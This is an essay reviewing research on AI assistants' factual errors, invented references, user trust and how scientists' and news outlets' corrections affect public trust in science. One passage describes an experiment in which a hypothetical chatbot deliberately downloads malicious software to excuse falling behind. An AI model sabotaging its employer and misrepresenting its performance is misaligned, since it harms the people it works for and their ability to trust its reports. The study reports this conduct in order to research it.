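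Some references that assistants cite do not exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on the skin condition were invented, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less misleading than inventing them.

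By contrast, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* reports that four chatbots invented no links or studies, though some links had stopped working. Volk and colleagues (2025) also found a low rate of invented references on topics where scientists largely agree. Perhaps this is because such topics have many stable official pages to link to, whereas a question about a particular rosacea treatment may call for a particular paper. If so, a user who learns from vaccine questions that an assistant's references are real will trust them too much on more obscure subjects.

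### What people get right with an assistant's help

All of these tests score what an assistant writes, but users need to end up with the right belief or decision, and how often they do can be very different from the assistant's score.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

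Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

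Users and models both left out relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users omitted details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

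Users often did not choose the right condition even when it came up. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users listed in their final answers. If users had picked from the suggestions at random, about 34% of their choices would have been correct, so they had very little ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

These models date from 2024. A better one might ask about the symptoms people forget to mention, but its benchmark score would not prove that it does. Bean and colleagues found that performance on medical exam questions was largely unrelated to performance with real users. When they replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, the simulated patients got better results than the people had. The high scores of the 2026 models on primary care cases may therefore be weak evidence of how much those models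 would help a worried parent.

Assistants seem to do better with simpler questions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from an assistant as from searching for themselves. To learn a party's policy, users only have to ask, but to get a diagnosis they also have to know which of their symptoms matter.

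Expertise also helps users judge an assistant's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions in their own field. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones, although they were far from perfect at spotting its errors. The value of an assistant's advice thus depends partly on how much the user already knows, and people who know little about a subject may benefit least, even though they have the most to learn.

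### Whether users can tell good answers from bad

Assistants give users few clues about when to doubt them. They declined to answer 0.5% of the questions in the EBU study, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Journalists repeatedly complained that the answers were confident whether or not they were right. In one case, Gemini was asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station because their spacecraft malfunctioned.

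Caveats do not help much if readers never reach them. For the NPR test, NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The assistant attributed the false story to a French magazine that had never published it, and the caveat that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

Many people seem to treat an assistant's confidence as a sign of accuracy. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Even the most favourable reading of the audits doesn't justify complete trust.

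The best evidence on which features of an answer affect trust comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects from gun control to vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral varied what accompanied the text, and also showed some people the same information as ordinary search results.

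In a realistic interface with clickable links, references raised trust just as much when the links were broken, invalid or invented. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, but they still did not trust the bad references less. People without a college degree responded most strongly to references. Citations similarly swayed the physicians, whether or not the AI's advice was correct.

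Participants also trusted an answer more if a large percentage of users had supposedly found it helpful than if a small percentage had, although the researchers had picked the percentages at random. Google's explanation of how its overviews work made no difference to trust on average.

Just learning that AI had produced the information made people less willing to share it. It also made them trust the information less in the main analysis, but that effect did not hold in one of the robustness checks. The results of the earlier experiment on COVID conspiracy theories were in the same direction.

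Such a label lowers trust in good and bad answers alike. Suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a user who cannot tell which are wrong accepts 90% of them. If a label cuts this to 80%, the user avoids 10 more false answers but rejects 90 more true ones. That might be worthwhile for drug doses, where one false answer can do great harm, but it would not be for most questions.

Marks of uncertainty should work better than a label because they can show which statements deserve doubt. Li and Aral tried this by highlighting in orange the passages where the model supposedly had low confidence and, for some participants, highlighting high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. Li and Aral conclude that showing a model's confidence reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low, but no participants saw green alone, so the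 experiment does not show that marking high confidence lowers trust by itself.

It is also unclear whether the loss of trust was bad. Someone who learns that a model is unsure of part of an answer should trust the whole answer somewhat less. To judge whether highlighting makes trust more appropriate, we would need to know whether people doubted the orange sentences more than the rest and whether those sentences were more often wrong, but Li and Aral asked only about each answer as a whole.

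The effects varied by subject. Highlighting significantly lowered trust in answers about vaccines, healthcare and climate change, while references did not significantly raise it on any of the three. Perhaps people already have firm views on whom to believe about these subjects, so a list of links changes little. But the samples for single topics were smaller, so the lack of a significant effect on one topic may be due to chance.

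Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, come closer to testing whether users can tell how much trust an assistant deserves. They compared a model's confidence in its answers, measured from the probabilities it assigned to them, with people's confidence in those answers after reading the model's explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's did. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate.

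The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, expressing doubt plainly where that confidence was low. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In these experiments, the models' internal confidence was often a useful guide to their reliability, but their usual wording did not reflect it.

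## How science's own errors and corrections affect public trust

Users who cannot tell an assistant's good answers from its bad ones will sometimes learn later that an answer was wrong. Predictions about how this affects their trust in experts draw on older research on errors by scientists and news outlets. The findings are fairly consistent on how errors lower trust, but much less so on what restores it.

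### News that science is broken

In *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science* (2021), Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson randomly assigned 4,497 US adults to read one of five types of article. Four were modelled on real science coverage:

- Discovery stories reported a breakthrough, such as an immunotherapy for leukaemia.
- "Counterfeit quest" stories were about dishonest scientists and retracted work, such as claims about eating behaviour.
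- "Crisis" stories blamed science as an institution for neglecting a problem, such as an "alarming increase in the number of retractions".
- "Problem explored" stories showed scientists working on such a problem, for example psychologists looking for ways to make their studies more reliable.

The control group read about baseball.

The Journalist's Resource reports in *By changing their framing of scientific failures and discoveries* that readers of the discovery stories trusted scientists most and readers of the crisis stories trusted them least. The counterfeit and problem-explored stories also had some negative effects, but fewer than the crisis stories. All the effects were small, and no type of story changed support for funding science.

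The story about a cheat did less harm than the one about a failing system. Readers can blame fraud on one bad scientist and take the retraction as a sign that others caught him. If the whole system is failing, it is less clear who would catch the next cheat.

Ophir told the University at Buffalo (2021) that putting a failure in context can "ameliorate" the harm. The results only partly support this, because "problem explored" stories still lowered trust. The stories seem to have differed in subject as well as framing, so framing may not explain the whole difference in trust.

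Readers' reactions also depended on how much they already trusted scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which Jamieson directs, reports that among people with high trust, those who thought the problem-focused stories were typical of science were more likely to believe that science corrects itself, while among people with low trust, those who thought so were less likely to believe it. This is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned people's views of what is typical, but it suggests that news of a failure can reassure people who trust scientists and confirm the suspicions of people who don't.

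In an earlier study, Jamieson found that only 29% of published "crisis" articles included the reassuring context that science corrects itself. Scientists had written about a third of the articles, so journalists were not solely to blame.

### Failed replications

Much of the "crisis" coverage concerned replication, or repeating a study to see whether its result holds. The best-known effort, the Reproducibility Project, repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed between a third and a half of the findings. *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) reports five studies by Wingen, Berkessel and Englich on how such news affects trust in psychologists.

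In the first study, 271 online participants guessed how many of the 100 findings had held up. The average guess was 61, and people who guessed higher trusted psychologists more (*r* = 0.33). In the second, the researchers told each of 269 other people that 39, 61 or 83 of the findings had held up. Average trust in the three groups was 4.63, 4.94 and 5.26 on a seven-point scale. The difference between the lowest and highest groups was moderate (*d* = 0.49), and a third study found almost the same difference.

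However, this compares people who heard a realistic figure, 39, with people who heard one that is far too high, 83. A better test of the bad news's effect is to compare the people who heard 39 with those who heard 61, which is about what people had assumed. That difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant. The replication crisis may therefore have reduced trust in psychologists less than the larger difference between the 39 and 83 groups suggests.

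A failed replication can also reduce trust in the scientists who did the original work. Mede et al. describe a 2020 experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which people found a study less credible, and its researchers less trustworthy, after someone failed to replicate it.

### Scientists who criticise their own work

Scientists might avoid admitting errors because they fear looking incompetent. A 2016 experiment by Hendriks and colleagues, described in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), suggests this fear is partly justified. In the experiment, a science blogger had overgeneralised a study's results. Readers rated his expertise lower if he admitted the error than if he did not, but rated his integrity and benevolence higher.

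This helps explain why studies of corrections seem to have conflicting results. A researcher who asked only about the blogger's competence would conclude that admitting errors damages trust, while one who asked only about his honesty would conclude that it builds trust. A single question about trust could show no effect, because the two changes might cancel out.

Altenmüller and colleagues then tested what happens when researchers doubt their own studies. In their first experiment, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr. Romberg, about one of his old studies. He said either that he now doubted the results because he saw weaknesses in the study, or that he had no doubts. He also said whether he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms that psychologists were discussing, such as publishing their data.

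Romberg's doubts raised the combined rating of his integrity and benevolence without lowering ratings of his expertise. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that Romberg seemed to have learned more about methods since the study, whereas the blogger seemed to have made a careless mistake that could happen again.

Romberg's plans affected his ratings much more than his doubts did. On a six-point scale, his average ratings for integrity and benevolence were between 3.4 and 3.8 when he rejected the reforms, and between 4.6 and 5.1 when he promised to adopt some or many of them. There was no significant difference between promising some and promising many.

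This experiment could not show whether modesty had raised trust or overconfidence had lowered it, so the second experiment, with 365 people, included a researcher who didn't say whether he doubted his findings. A separate interview was about reforms. The table gives the average ratings out of 6.

| What the researcher expressed | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of future research |
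|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about his earlier findings | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Neither certainty nor doubt | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| Doubt about his earlier findings | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| Refusal to adopt reforms | 4.83 | 4.03 | 3.46 |
| Indecision about reforms | 4.86 | 4.38 | 3.76 |
| Intention to adopt reforms | 5.22 | 4.98 | 4.31 |

The researcher who expressed doubt did not score significantly higher than the one who expressed neither doubt nor certainty. The apparent benefit of self-criticism in the first experiment may therefore have come mostly from lower trust in the overconfident researcher. Promising reform raised trust compared with being undecided, but being undecided about good practice may itself lower trust, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of the promise.

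Both samples were well educated, and the first experiment excluded 105 people who misunderstood what Romberg said. The results therefore apply more to attentive readers than to people skimming the news. Also, nobody had shown that either researcher's findings were wrong, and it is probably easier to volunteer a doubt than to admit an error that someone else has exposed.

In experiments, when a finding fails to replicate, people trust a scientist who admits having been wrong more than one who insists that the finding is real. But the admission does little or nothing to increase trust in the scientist's field or in science as a whole.

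People may also judge humility differently depending on who describes it. In five studies with 2,034 participants, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that describing a scientist as intellectually humble (willing to admit that their knowledge may be incomplete) raised trust in that scientist. According to Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility*, attempts to communicate humility directly had mixed results. A plausible reason is that anyone can claim to be humble.

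### Trust in a whole field

Restoring trust in a whole field seems harder. In Wingen's last three studies, everyone except one comparison group in the first of the three learned that only 39 of 100 findings had held up. Some then read something that might restore their trust. The table compares their average trust in psychologists, out of 7, with that of people in the same study who read only the bad news.

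| What participants also read | Bad news only | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology has become more open | 4.66 | 4.80 |
| Hidden differences between people and experiments caused the failures | 4.76 | 4.80 |
| Bad research practices caused the failures | 4.76 | 4.45 |
| Bad practices were the cause, and reforms have not helped | 4.35 | 4.32 |
| Bad practices were the cause, and reforms have worked | 4.35 | 4.54 |

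None of these additions made a significant difference. Even people who read that 83 of 100 recent studies had held up, thanks to the reforms, trusted psychologists only 0.19 points more than people who read just the bad news.

In *The replicability crisis and people's self-reported trust in psychological science*, Anvari and Lakens (2019) divided 1,129 people into four groups. One read neutral information about psychology, and another read about failed replications. The third also read about bad practices that might have caused the failures, and the fourth read about the failures, the practices and proposed reforms. Reading about the failures, with or without the bad practices, lowered trust in past research but did not significantly change trust in future research. People who also read about the reforms trusted future research less than the neutral group did.

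Anvari and Lakens suggest that people were dismayed to learn that researchers were not already being transparent. Altenmüller and colleagues mention that the reforms may instead have seemed too weak, or that people may have reacted badly because the text on reforms opened with the failures, while the other texts opened with the history of psychology.

Methner, Dahme and Menzel (2023), in *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science*, suspected that the explanations in earlier studies had been too short. Anvari and Lakens had used about 160 words, and Wingen about 300 at most. Methner and colleagues instead showed 390 people in Germany an animated video. One group watched seven and a half minutes about the crisis and its causes. The other watched the same material plus three and a half minutes about reforms, including how they had spread to psychological societies, funding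 policies, job advertisements and teaching.

| Trust, out of 7 | Crisis only | Crisis and reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Current findings | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Findings from before the crisis | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The longer video raised trust in researchers slightly (*d* = 0.26). This conflicts little with the earlier results, because Wingen's study of openness had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 and could easily have missed one of 0.26. Its estimate was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.18 to 0.39) that includes 0.26.

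The studies also made different comparisons. Anvari and Lakens compared people who had read about reforms with people who had not heard about the crisis, while everyone in Methner and colleagues' experiment had heard about it. Explaining reforms might restore some of the trust lost to news of the crisis but still leave people less trusting than before. Methner and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much of the lost trust returned, because no group watched a neutral video.

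The fall in trust in older findings may be the most encouraging result. People who learned about the reforms trusted older work less and newer work more, as they should if the reforms have made research more reliable. But their average trust across old and new findings was lower than the other group's, so a survey that asked only about "psychological findings" might have made the video look harmful.

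Methner and colleagues measured trust immediately after the video, so the effect may not have lasted. *Does a Scientific Breakthrough Increase Confidence in Science?* tracked US opinion after heavy news coverage of the first human trial of a Zika vaccine in 2016. People paid more attention to Zika news for at least six weeks, but the rise in trust in science lasted only two.

### When a news outlet retracts a story

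News outlets face a similar problem, because a correction tells readers about an error they might never have noticed. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed that included a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) post about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The real CBC had published and later retracted a story based on this man's claims.

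Participants then saw a second feed. Some saw a post in which CBC admitted that the reporting "fell short of our standards", some saw a post in which an outside critic questioned the story, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. The table shows how each version changed people's answers compared with seeing neither post. Both scales run from 1 to 4.

| Second feed | Gain in accuracy of belief | Loss of trust in the CBC |
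|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Outside criticism | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Among people who saw just the retraction, 19% still thought the claim was accurate, compared with 63% of those who saw neither post. The effect on perceived accuracy (*d* = 0.91) was much larger than the effect on trust (*d* = 0.12). Adding the critic's post made the retraction less effective, perhaps because it confused people.

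The retraction may have worked better than the criticism because it was clearer. The CBC admitted that its reporting was unreliable, while the critic only asked why it had relied on such a source. A critic who said outright that the story was false might have persuaded more people.

### Damage or appropriate adjustment

Freitag and colleagues call the loss of trust reputational damage. But the people who saw neither post didn't know about the CBC's error, so their level of trust in it isn't necessarily the right one. Whether the loss was appropriate depends on what a retraction shows about an outlet's reliability.

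Suppose a careful outlet gets 20 of every 1,000 stories wrong and retracts 16 of them, while a careless outlet gets 60 wrong and retracts 12. A reader thinks her outlet is equally likely to be either kind, then learns that one of its stories was false.

| What the reader learns | Such stories per 1,000, careful outlet | Such stories per 1,000, careless outlet | Chance that her outlet is careful |
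|---|---|---|---|
| The story was false | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| It was false and the outlet retracted it | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| It was false and the outlet let it stand | 4 | 48 | 8% |

The error alone should make her trust the outlet less. The retraction should then raise her trust by more than the error lowered it, because in this example careful outlets retract a much larger share of their errors than careless ones do. If both kinds retracted half of their errors, the chance that her outlet is careful would stay at 25% after the retraction, and she would be right to trust it less than she did before the error.

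Participants in Freitag and colleagues' study did not know how often the CBC makes or corrects errors, so it was reasonable for them to lose a little trust in it, less than 4% of the scale's range. Those who trusted the media most in general lost the most trust in the CBC, as one would expect if they had thought such errors were rarer than they are. They may also have felt let down.

Some of the trust that scientists lose may have rested on unrealistic expectations. Hyde found that transparency about bad news, such as failed experiments, lowers trust, according to a Phys.org report carried by Slashdot. He blames the public's "storybook image" of scientists who never make mistakes. If he is right, hearing about ordinary failures partly corrects overtrust. Wingen's participants, for example, guessed on average that 61 of the 100 psychology findings had held up, well above the real figure, so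 some loss of trust in such findings was appropriate.

Jamieson argues that "crisis" stories can unjustifiably reduce confidence in science by treating particular problems as proof that science as a whole is broken. This concern is reasonable, because failures in psychology give people little reason to doubt an established result in chemistry. But Ophir and Jamieson's experiment cannot show how much of the loss of confidence was unjustified. For instance, they asked readers how often scientists catch one another's mistakes, and nobody knows the true rate well enough to say which readers came closest.

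Even if readers respond reasonably, an outlet may have an incentive to stay silent about its errors. Readers cannot hold an error against an outlet if they never hear about it, so an outlet that hides its errors can keep more trust than one that admits them, at least until someone finds out.

### When trust recovers

Whether trust recovers seems to depend on who corrects the error, what kind of error it was and what they promise to do about it. Experiments have mostly tested these factors separately, so how they combine is uncertain.

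Trust rises most clearly when individual scientists correct themselves. Admitting an error is evidence of honesty partly because it could damage the scientist's reputation, and it would be weaker evidence from a source with nothing to lose. People may also sympathise with someone who struggles. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Sharing failures boosts perceptions of scientists and public support for science* describes research in which scientists who talked about their failures made a better impression because people identified with them. Both explanations depend on the source being a person, although a newspaper also has a reputation to protect.

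People are more forgiving of some errors than others. Wingen's participants trusted psychologists more when they read that hidden differences had caused the failed replications than when they read that bad practices had (4.80 versus 4.45). Blaming someone for cutting corners assumes they could have chosen otherwise. People can also consider whether an error is likely to happen again, which they can do for objects too. If a thermometer gave a wrong reading because its battery was low, its owner can trust it again after replacing the battery.

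Romberg's promise to change his own methods raised trust much more than descriptions of reforms across psychology did. This may be partly because he could keep his promise and others could blame him if he broke it, while no single psychologist can promise change for the whole field.

People can check whether a source's later results hold up, so even a source that isn't a person with a reputation can build a better track record. In principle, that record is the best reason to trust the source again. In Wingen's final study, however, reading about 83 successful replications did not significantly raise trust. Participants read about the record in a short text instead of seeing it build up over time, and the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

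## Whether visible AI errors lead people to distrust science

Some people fear that when a chatbot misreports a sound paper, the public will trust scientists less, even though the scientists who wrote it did nothing wrong. A scientist who retracts a paper, by contrast, is correcting their own mistake.

The psychologists Gale Sinatra and Barbara Hofer made this argument in a 2023 article in The Conversation on how generative AI could promote science denial. They had each asked ChatGPT to list their publications, and it gave them a few real ones and a larger number that were plausible but made up. As more people use generative AI, they wrote, "we believe trust is likely to erode further than it already has." In the European Broadcasting Union's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), its media director, Jean Philip De Tender, expressed a broader fear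 that "when people don't know what to trust, they end up trusting nothing at all."

Neither article gives evidence that AI errors have made anyone trust science less. The fear is plausible, but it depends on several things happening in turn.

### From one error to distrust of science

For an AI error to make a user distrust science, the user first has to notice it. Then they have to blame someone for it, which could mean the assistant, the company behind it or the scientists it cited. Finally, they have to conclude that scientists in general are unreliable, rather than only that all AI systems or the cited source are.

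Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 users the same wrong account of a study. The percentages in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Step | Share who take it | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| They get the wrong answer | | 1,000 |
| They notice that it is wrong | 40% | 400 |
| They blame the scientists at least partly | 25% | 100 |
| They think less of scientists in general | 20% | 20 |

If each of the last 20 users loses 5 points of trust in scientists on a 100-point scale, average trust across all 1,000 users falls by 0.1 points. If each of the 400 who noticed the error loses 10 points of trust in the assistant, the average falls by 4 points, 40 times as much. Ten such errors in a year could lower average trust in scientists by 1 point, but only if trust didn't recover between errors.

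The average might also hide a larger effect on people who are already suspicious of scientists. Suppose half of the users trust scientists. Of these, 10% blame scientists for the error, and 5% of those who blame them then generalise. Among the suspicious half, the figures are 40% and 35%. The simple averages are still about 25% and 20%, but 29 users end up thinking less of scientists instead of 20, and 28 of those 29 were already suspicious. AI errors could therefore widen the gap between people who trust science and people who don't, while hardly changing the national average.

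### Who notices

In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 53.3% agreed that they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, and about 22% disagreed (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Those who disagreed may have used AI very little, or they may have believed the wrong answers they got.

Most respondents (74.4%) also agreed that even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong, although only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate". Someone who already expects an assistant to make mistakes has less reason to change their mind about anything when it makes one.

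The reactions people report are consistent with this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in AI, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who reported a significant loss had apparently never heard of hallucinations before the survey showed them an example. As more people learn about hallucinations, fewer will be surprised this way. But these changes in trust are self-reported, and they concern trust in AI, not in experts.

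People also seem to check less than they think they should. A British survey, BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), timed people's responses to statements to find which they "instinctively" agreed with. By this measure, 64% thought people should look out for mistakes in AI output, but only 38% said they would question an AI summary.

Errors that nobody notices do not directly lower trust in anyone, but they leave users with false beliefs and too much trust in the assistant. This is arguably worse than the loss of trust that Sinatra and Hofer fear. Users are more likely to trust an assistant appropriately if its errors are easy to see.

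### Why an AI's error counts against other AI

In 13 experiments with a total of 3,724 participants, reported in *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people generalise one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise one person's failure to other people.

In the first experiment, participants read a news story about Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm was to blame for the cut, and others that a person was. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky. Several later experiments varied what participants knew about the second algorithm or person. The table shows average ratings from 1 (unlikely to make wrong calculations) to 7 (likely).

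| Experiment | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, Arkansas and Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Unemployment benefits, no further information | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, participants read that the algorithms (or people) had little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, the algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, the algorithm assists a person who decides | 4.30 | |

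Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as more alike than humans. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people doing it at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect. The gap between algorithms and people nearly disappeared when participants read that different contractors had built the algorithms, which had little in common. It also disappeared when a person made the final decision.

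People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as people who scored badly, and people who worked or had trained in technology showed the effect too.

None of these comparisons included people who had not read about a failure, so part of the gap might reflect how often people already expected algorithms to fail. The result for algorithms with little in common makes this less likely, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted even when people knew the algorithms differed. People may also think differently about a chatbot they use every day than about these algorithms, which calculated benefits and looked for fraud.

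*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) found something similar for bad behaviour. In the first experiment, with 720 people, a company's assistant, either a chatbot or a human, deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then thought worse of that assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The assistant's misconduct made them think worse of the whole group only when the assistant was an AI.

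The comparison in the second experiment is a little unfair to AI, because everyone knows many humans who have never sabotaged their employer. The first experiment is more relevant to scientists because it concerns an occupation rather than humans in general. It suggests that people do generalise from one member of an occupation to the rest, although the human assistant in that experiment had actually done something wrong.

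People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over only partly from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task expected it to be only 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Some of this link may exist only because optimistic people give high ratings throughout. If only about a third of a change in trust carries over to another task by the same AI, probably no more of it carries over to human scientists.

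Algorithmic transference may even protect scientists from blame, because someone who thinks "AI makes things up" can explain a false answer without faulting the researchers it cites. In one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants attributed an algorithm's calculations to internal causes more than they did a person's. If people think about chatbots the same way, they should mostly blame the chatbot. None of these experiments measured trust in human experts, though, so this is a guess.

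The protection would have a drawback. Assistants differ a good deal in accuracy, so a user who gives up on all of them after one bad answer from the least accurate will place too little trust in the more reliable ones.

### Whether people blame the cited source

When an assistant names its source, users can blame that source for the assistant's errors. The BBC and Ipsos study is the most direct evidence on this, although it is about news. In May 2025, Ipsos showed 2,000 UK adults one of four real AI news summaries, each with a different kind of error. Half also read a note saying that journalists had checked the summary and found errors of that kind. In separate two-hour workshops, 36 people discussed the same summaries.

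Telling people about the errors lowered their trust in AI summaries. The share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points. When Ipsos asked who was at fault, 20% blamed the AI technology, 18% the companies that provide it and 13% the news providers.

Some people do blame the source, though fewer than blame the AI. More people thought news providers had some responsibility for such summaries. When Ipsos asked who should ensure that AI answers are accurate, 23% said news providers should answer for content associated with their names, and 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. But a person can expect the BBC to complain about a bad summary without trusting the BBC's own reporting any less.

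BBC and Ipsos also claim that the loss of trust extends "most critically, to the original source", but they report no measured fall in trust in any outlet. Their design was well suited to finding one, because they could have asked both halves of the sample about their trust in the outlet in the summary and compared the answers. The claim instead seems to rest on the figures for blame and on comments from the workshops. One woman said that an error almost made her not want to believe the listed sources. Another predicted that people might begin to distrust the BBC but said this would be unfair, so she evidently did not blame the BBC herself.

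The BBC also has an interest in the conclusion, since it wants AI companies to treat its journalism more carefully. The conclusion may still be right, but that interest is a reason to rely on what Ipsos measured instead.

AI errors may harm the named source more when they change the meaning of a story. Participants in the workshops tended to blame the AI for a technical slip such as a wrong date, but they put more of the blame on the source when, for example, the AI misreported a key figure or presented an opinion as fact.

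If this also holds for science, the errors that harm scientists most may be those that users never recognise as the AI's. Suppose researchers find that a supplement shortened colds by half a day in one group of patients, and an assistant tells a man that researchers have shown it prevents colds. He takes it all winter and still catches three colds. He doesn't know that the assistant changed the finding, so he blames the researchers for exaggerating. This kind of error is probably common, because AI summaries often make findings sound more general than the researchers did.

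In the table of illustrative figures, this man would not count as someone who noticed the assistant's error. Yet he loses trust in scientists and none in the assistant, which is the opposite of what appropriate trust requires. An invented reference is less likely to have this effect, because a user who looks for the paper and can't find it will probably suspect the assistant.

### Errors within research

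An assistant's false description of a paper is no evidence against the paper. But scientists use AI too, and if a paper itself contains something an AI invented, then a scientist, the reviewers and the editors all failed to check it. The reader then has a real reason to trust that paper less, and perhaps a small reason to trust the whole system of checks less.

Longoni and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles this second case. Participants read that either an algorithm or an employee at a county police department had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust a police department in another state that used an algorithm, or a person, for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person. Some of this gap may reflect a general dislike of police algorithms, because every participant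 read about a failure before giving a rating. Still, the result suggests that people trust an organisation less for choosing to rely on AI.

In *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, a nationally representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK, 34% to 40% said they would trust the science and the scientists less if the researchers had used generative AI. While 77% supported public funding for research in general, 42% supported it for research involving generative AI. The drop was largest among scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger and female respondents. Some of these groups are usually among the strongest supporters of science, so scientists who use AI might lose the trust of people who don't normally doubt them.

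The question was about the use of AI and did not mention errors. It also asked people to predict their own reactions. Someone who says AI would lower their trust in research may not react at all to a particular cancer trial whose researchers used AI to tidy up their English.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) suggests one reason for such a reaction. If AI agents increasingly draft, analyse and even partly design studies, the public may reasonably ask whether the scientists who sign them understand their own claims. This doubt about expertise is especially awkward because laypeople trust a scientist's conclusion on the assumption that the scientist did the research behind it.

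People also rate scientists who work on AI lower than scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a US survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which people rated both groups on a five-point scale. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in perceived competence was less than half as large (3.65 against 3.91). Respondents were especially likely to think that AI science causes unintended consequences.

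This low opinion of AI scientists does not seem to have spread to other scientists. Ratings of science in general did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, a year in which many Americans started using chatbots. But the low ratings concern the people who build AI, and the public might not distinguish as readily between a biologist who uses AI carelessly and other scientists.

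### Invented references in scientific papers

There is now good evidence that AI errors are getting into the scientific literature. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes how Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, learned that an AI tool had added an invented reference to one of his papers. The journal noticed it before publication. Topaz told Bove he felt "deeply embarrassed", and he and his colleagues then audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for the same problem.

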